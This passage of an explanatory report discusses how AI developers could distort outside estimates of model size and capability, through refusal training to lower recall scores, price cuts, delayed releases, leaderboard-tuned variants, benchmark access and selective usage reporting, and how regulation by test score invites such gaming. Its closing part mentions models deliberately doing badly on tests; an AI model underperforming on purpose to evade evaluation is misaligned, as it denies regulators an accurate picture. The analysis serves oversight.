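The errors discussed so far are accidental. A company could also create errors deliberately to look smaller, weaker or stronger than it is, though some would be much harder to create than others.

A developer can easily lower the estimate of a model's size by training it to refuse more questions. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to decline enough obscure questions to lose ten points on the recall test, the combined estimate in the worked example would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 trillion parameters. Refusals can also have a large effect when the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Meta publishes Llama 4 Scout's size as 109 billion parameters, but the model's recall score implies about 18 billion, and Li suspects heavy refusal training is the reason.

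Cutting prices is a more expensive way to lower the estimate. Halving the price of GPT-5.5 would halve the price-based estimate and lower the combined one to 1.5 trillion, but OpenAI would lose half its revenue from the model unless customers used it more. A low price is therefore more credible evidence of low costs when a model is heavily used than when few people buy it.

A company that delays a release gives up sales, but it can also hide how far ahead it is. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. An outsider who had noticed only that no new model appeared couldn't have known whether the cause was security concerns, a technical failure, or a wish to keep a finished model secret.

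Companies can also make released models look better than they are. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to a leaderboard based on people's votes. That version was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the model Meta released. They also note that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained on the problems, but an analyst should give such a score less weight than one from a test the company has never seen.

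Selective reporting of usage data may be the easiest way for a company to distort outside estimates, because it can choose which week, product or customers to report, and outsiders can't check the choice. An analyst should be especially suspicious if a company stops publishing a regular statistic just as it would have become unflattering.

Revenue in a stock market filing is probably the hardest signal to fake, because a false figure can lead to prosecution, but it can still depend on a few buyers. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers, which Anthropic didn't name, accounted for roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8 billion. Without them, the company would still have earned about $25 billion, ten times what all its customers paid in the same months of 2025. More than 11,900 customers brought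 in at least $100,000 each over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. One large buyer changing its plans could therefore explain a bad quarter, but not growth on this scale.

### When rules depend on a signal

Distorting a signal that isn't worth the trouble to distort today may become worthwhile once a law depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

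Suppose a regulator uses a recall test to find models above some size. At first, 90% of small models and 20% of large ones score below the limit, so a low score favours "small" by 4.5 to 1. The regulator then imposes expensive duties on every model that scores above the limit. If half of the large models that used to exceed the limit now refuse enough questions to score below it, 60% of large models score low, and a low score favours "small" by only 1.5 to 1. The open-weight models used for calibration wouldn't reveal the change, because their sizes are public and their developers gain nothing by hiding them.

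A high score would remain fairly good evidence that a model is large, since no company would want one. The regulator could still use the test to decide which models to investigate, but it shouldn't exempt a model because of a low score.

Public benchmarks have become less useful even without laws that depend on their scores. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included some of them. They recommend tests with new questions every month, questions that software generates during the test, and private question sets with strict access controls. These measures make it harder to prepare for particular questions, but they don't stop a model from refusing to answer or deliberately doing badly. To catch that, a regulator needs a second signal that would be expensive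 to distort in the same direction. For example, a model that seems small on a recall test but is slow, costly to run and popular despite a high price deserves a closer look.
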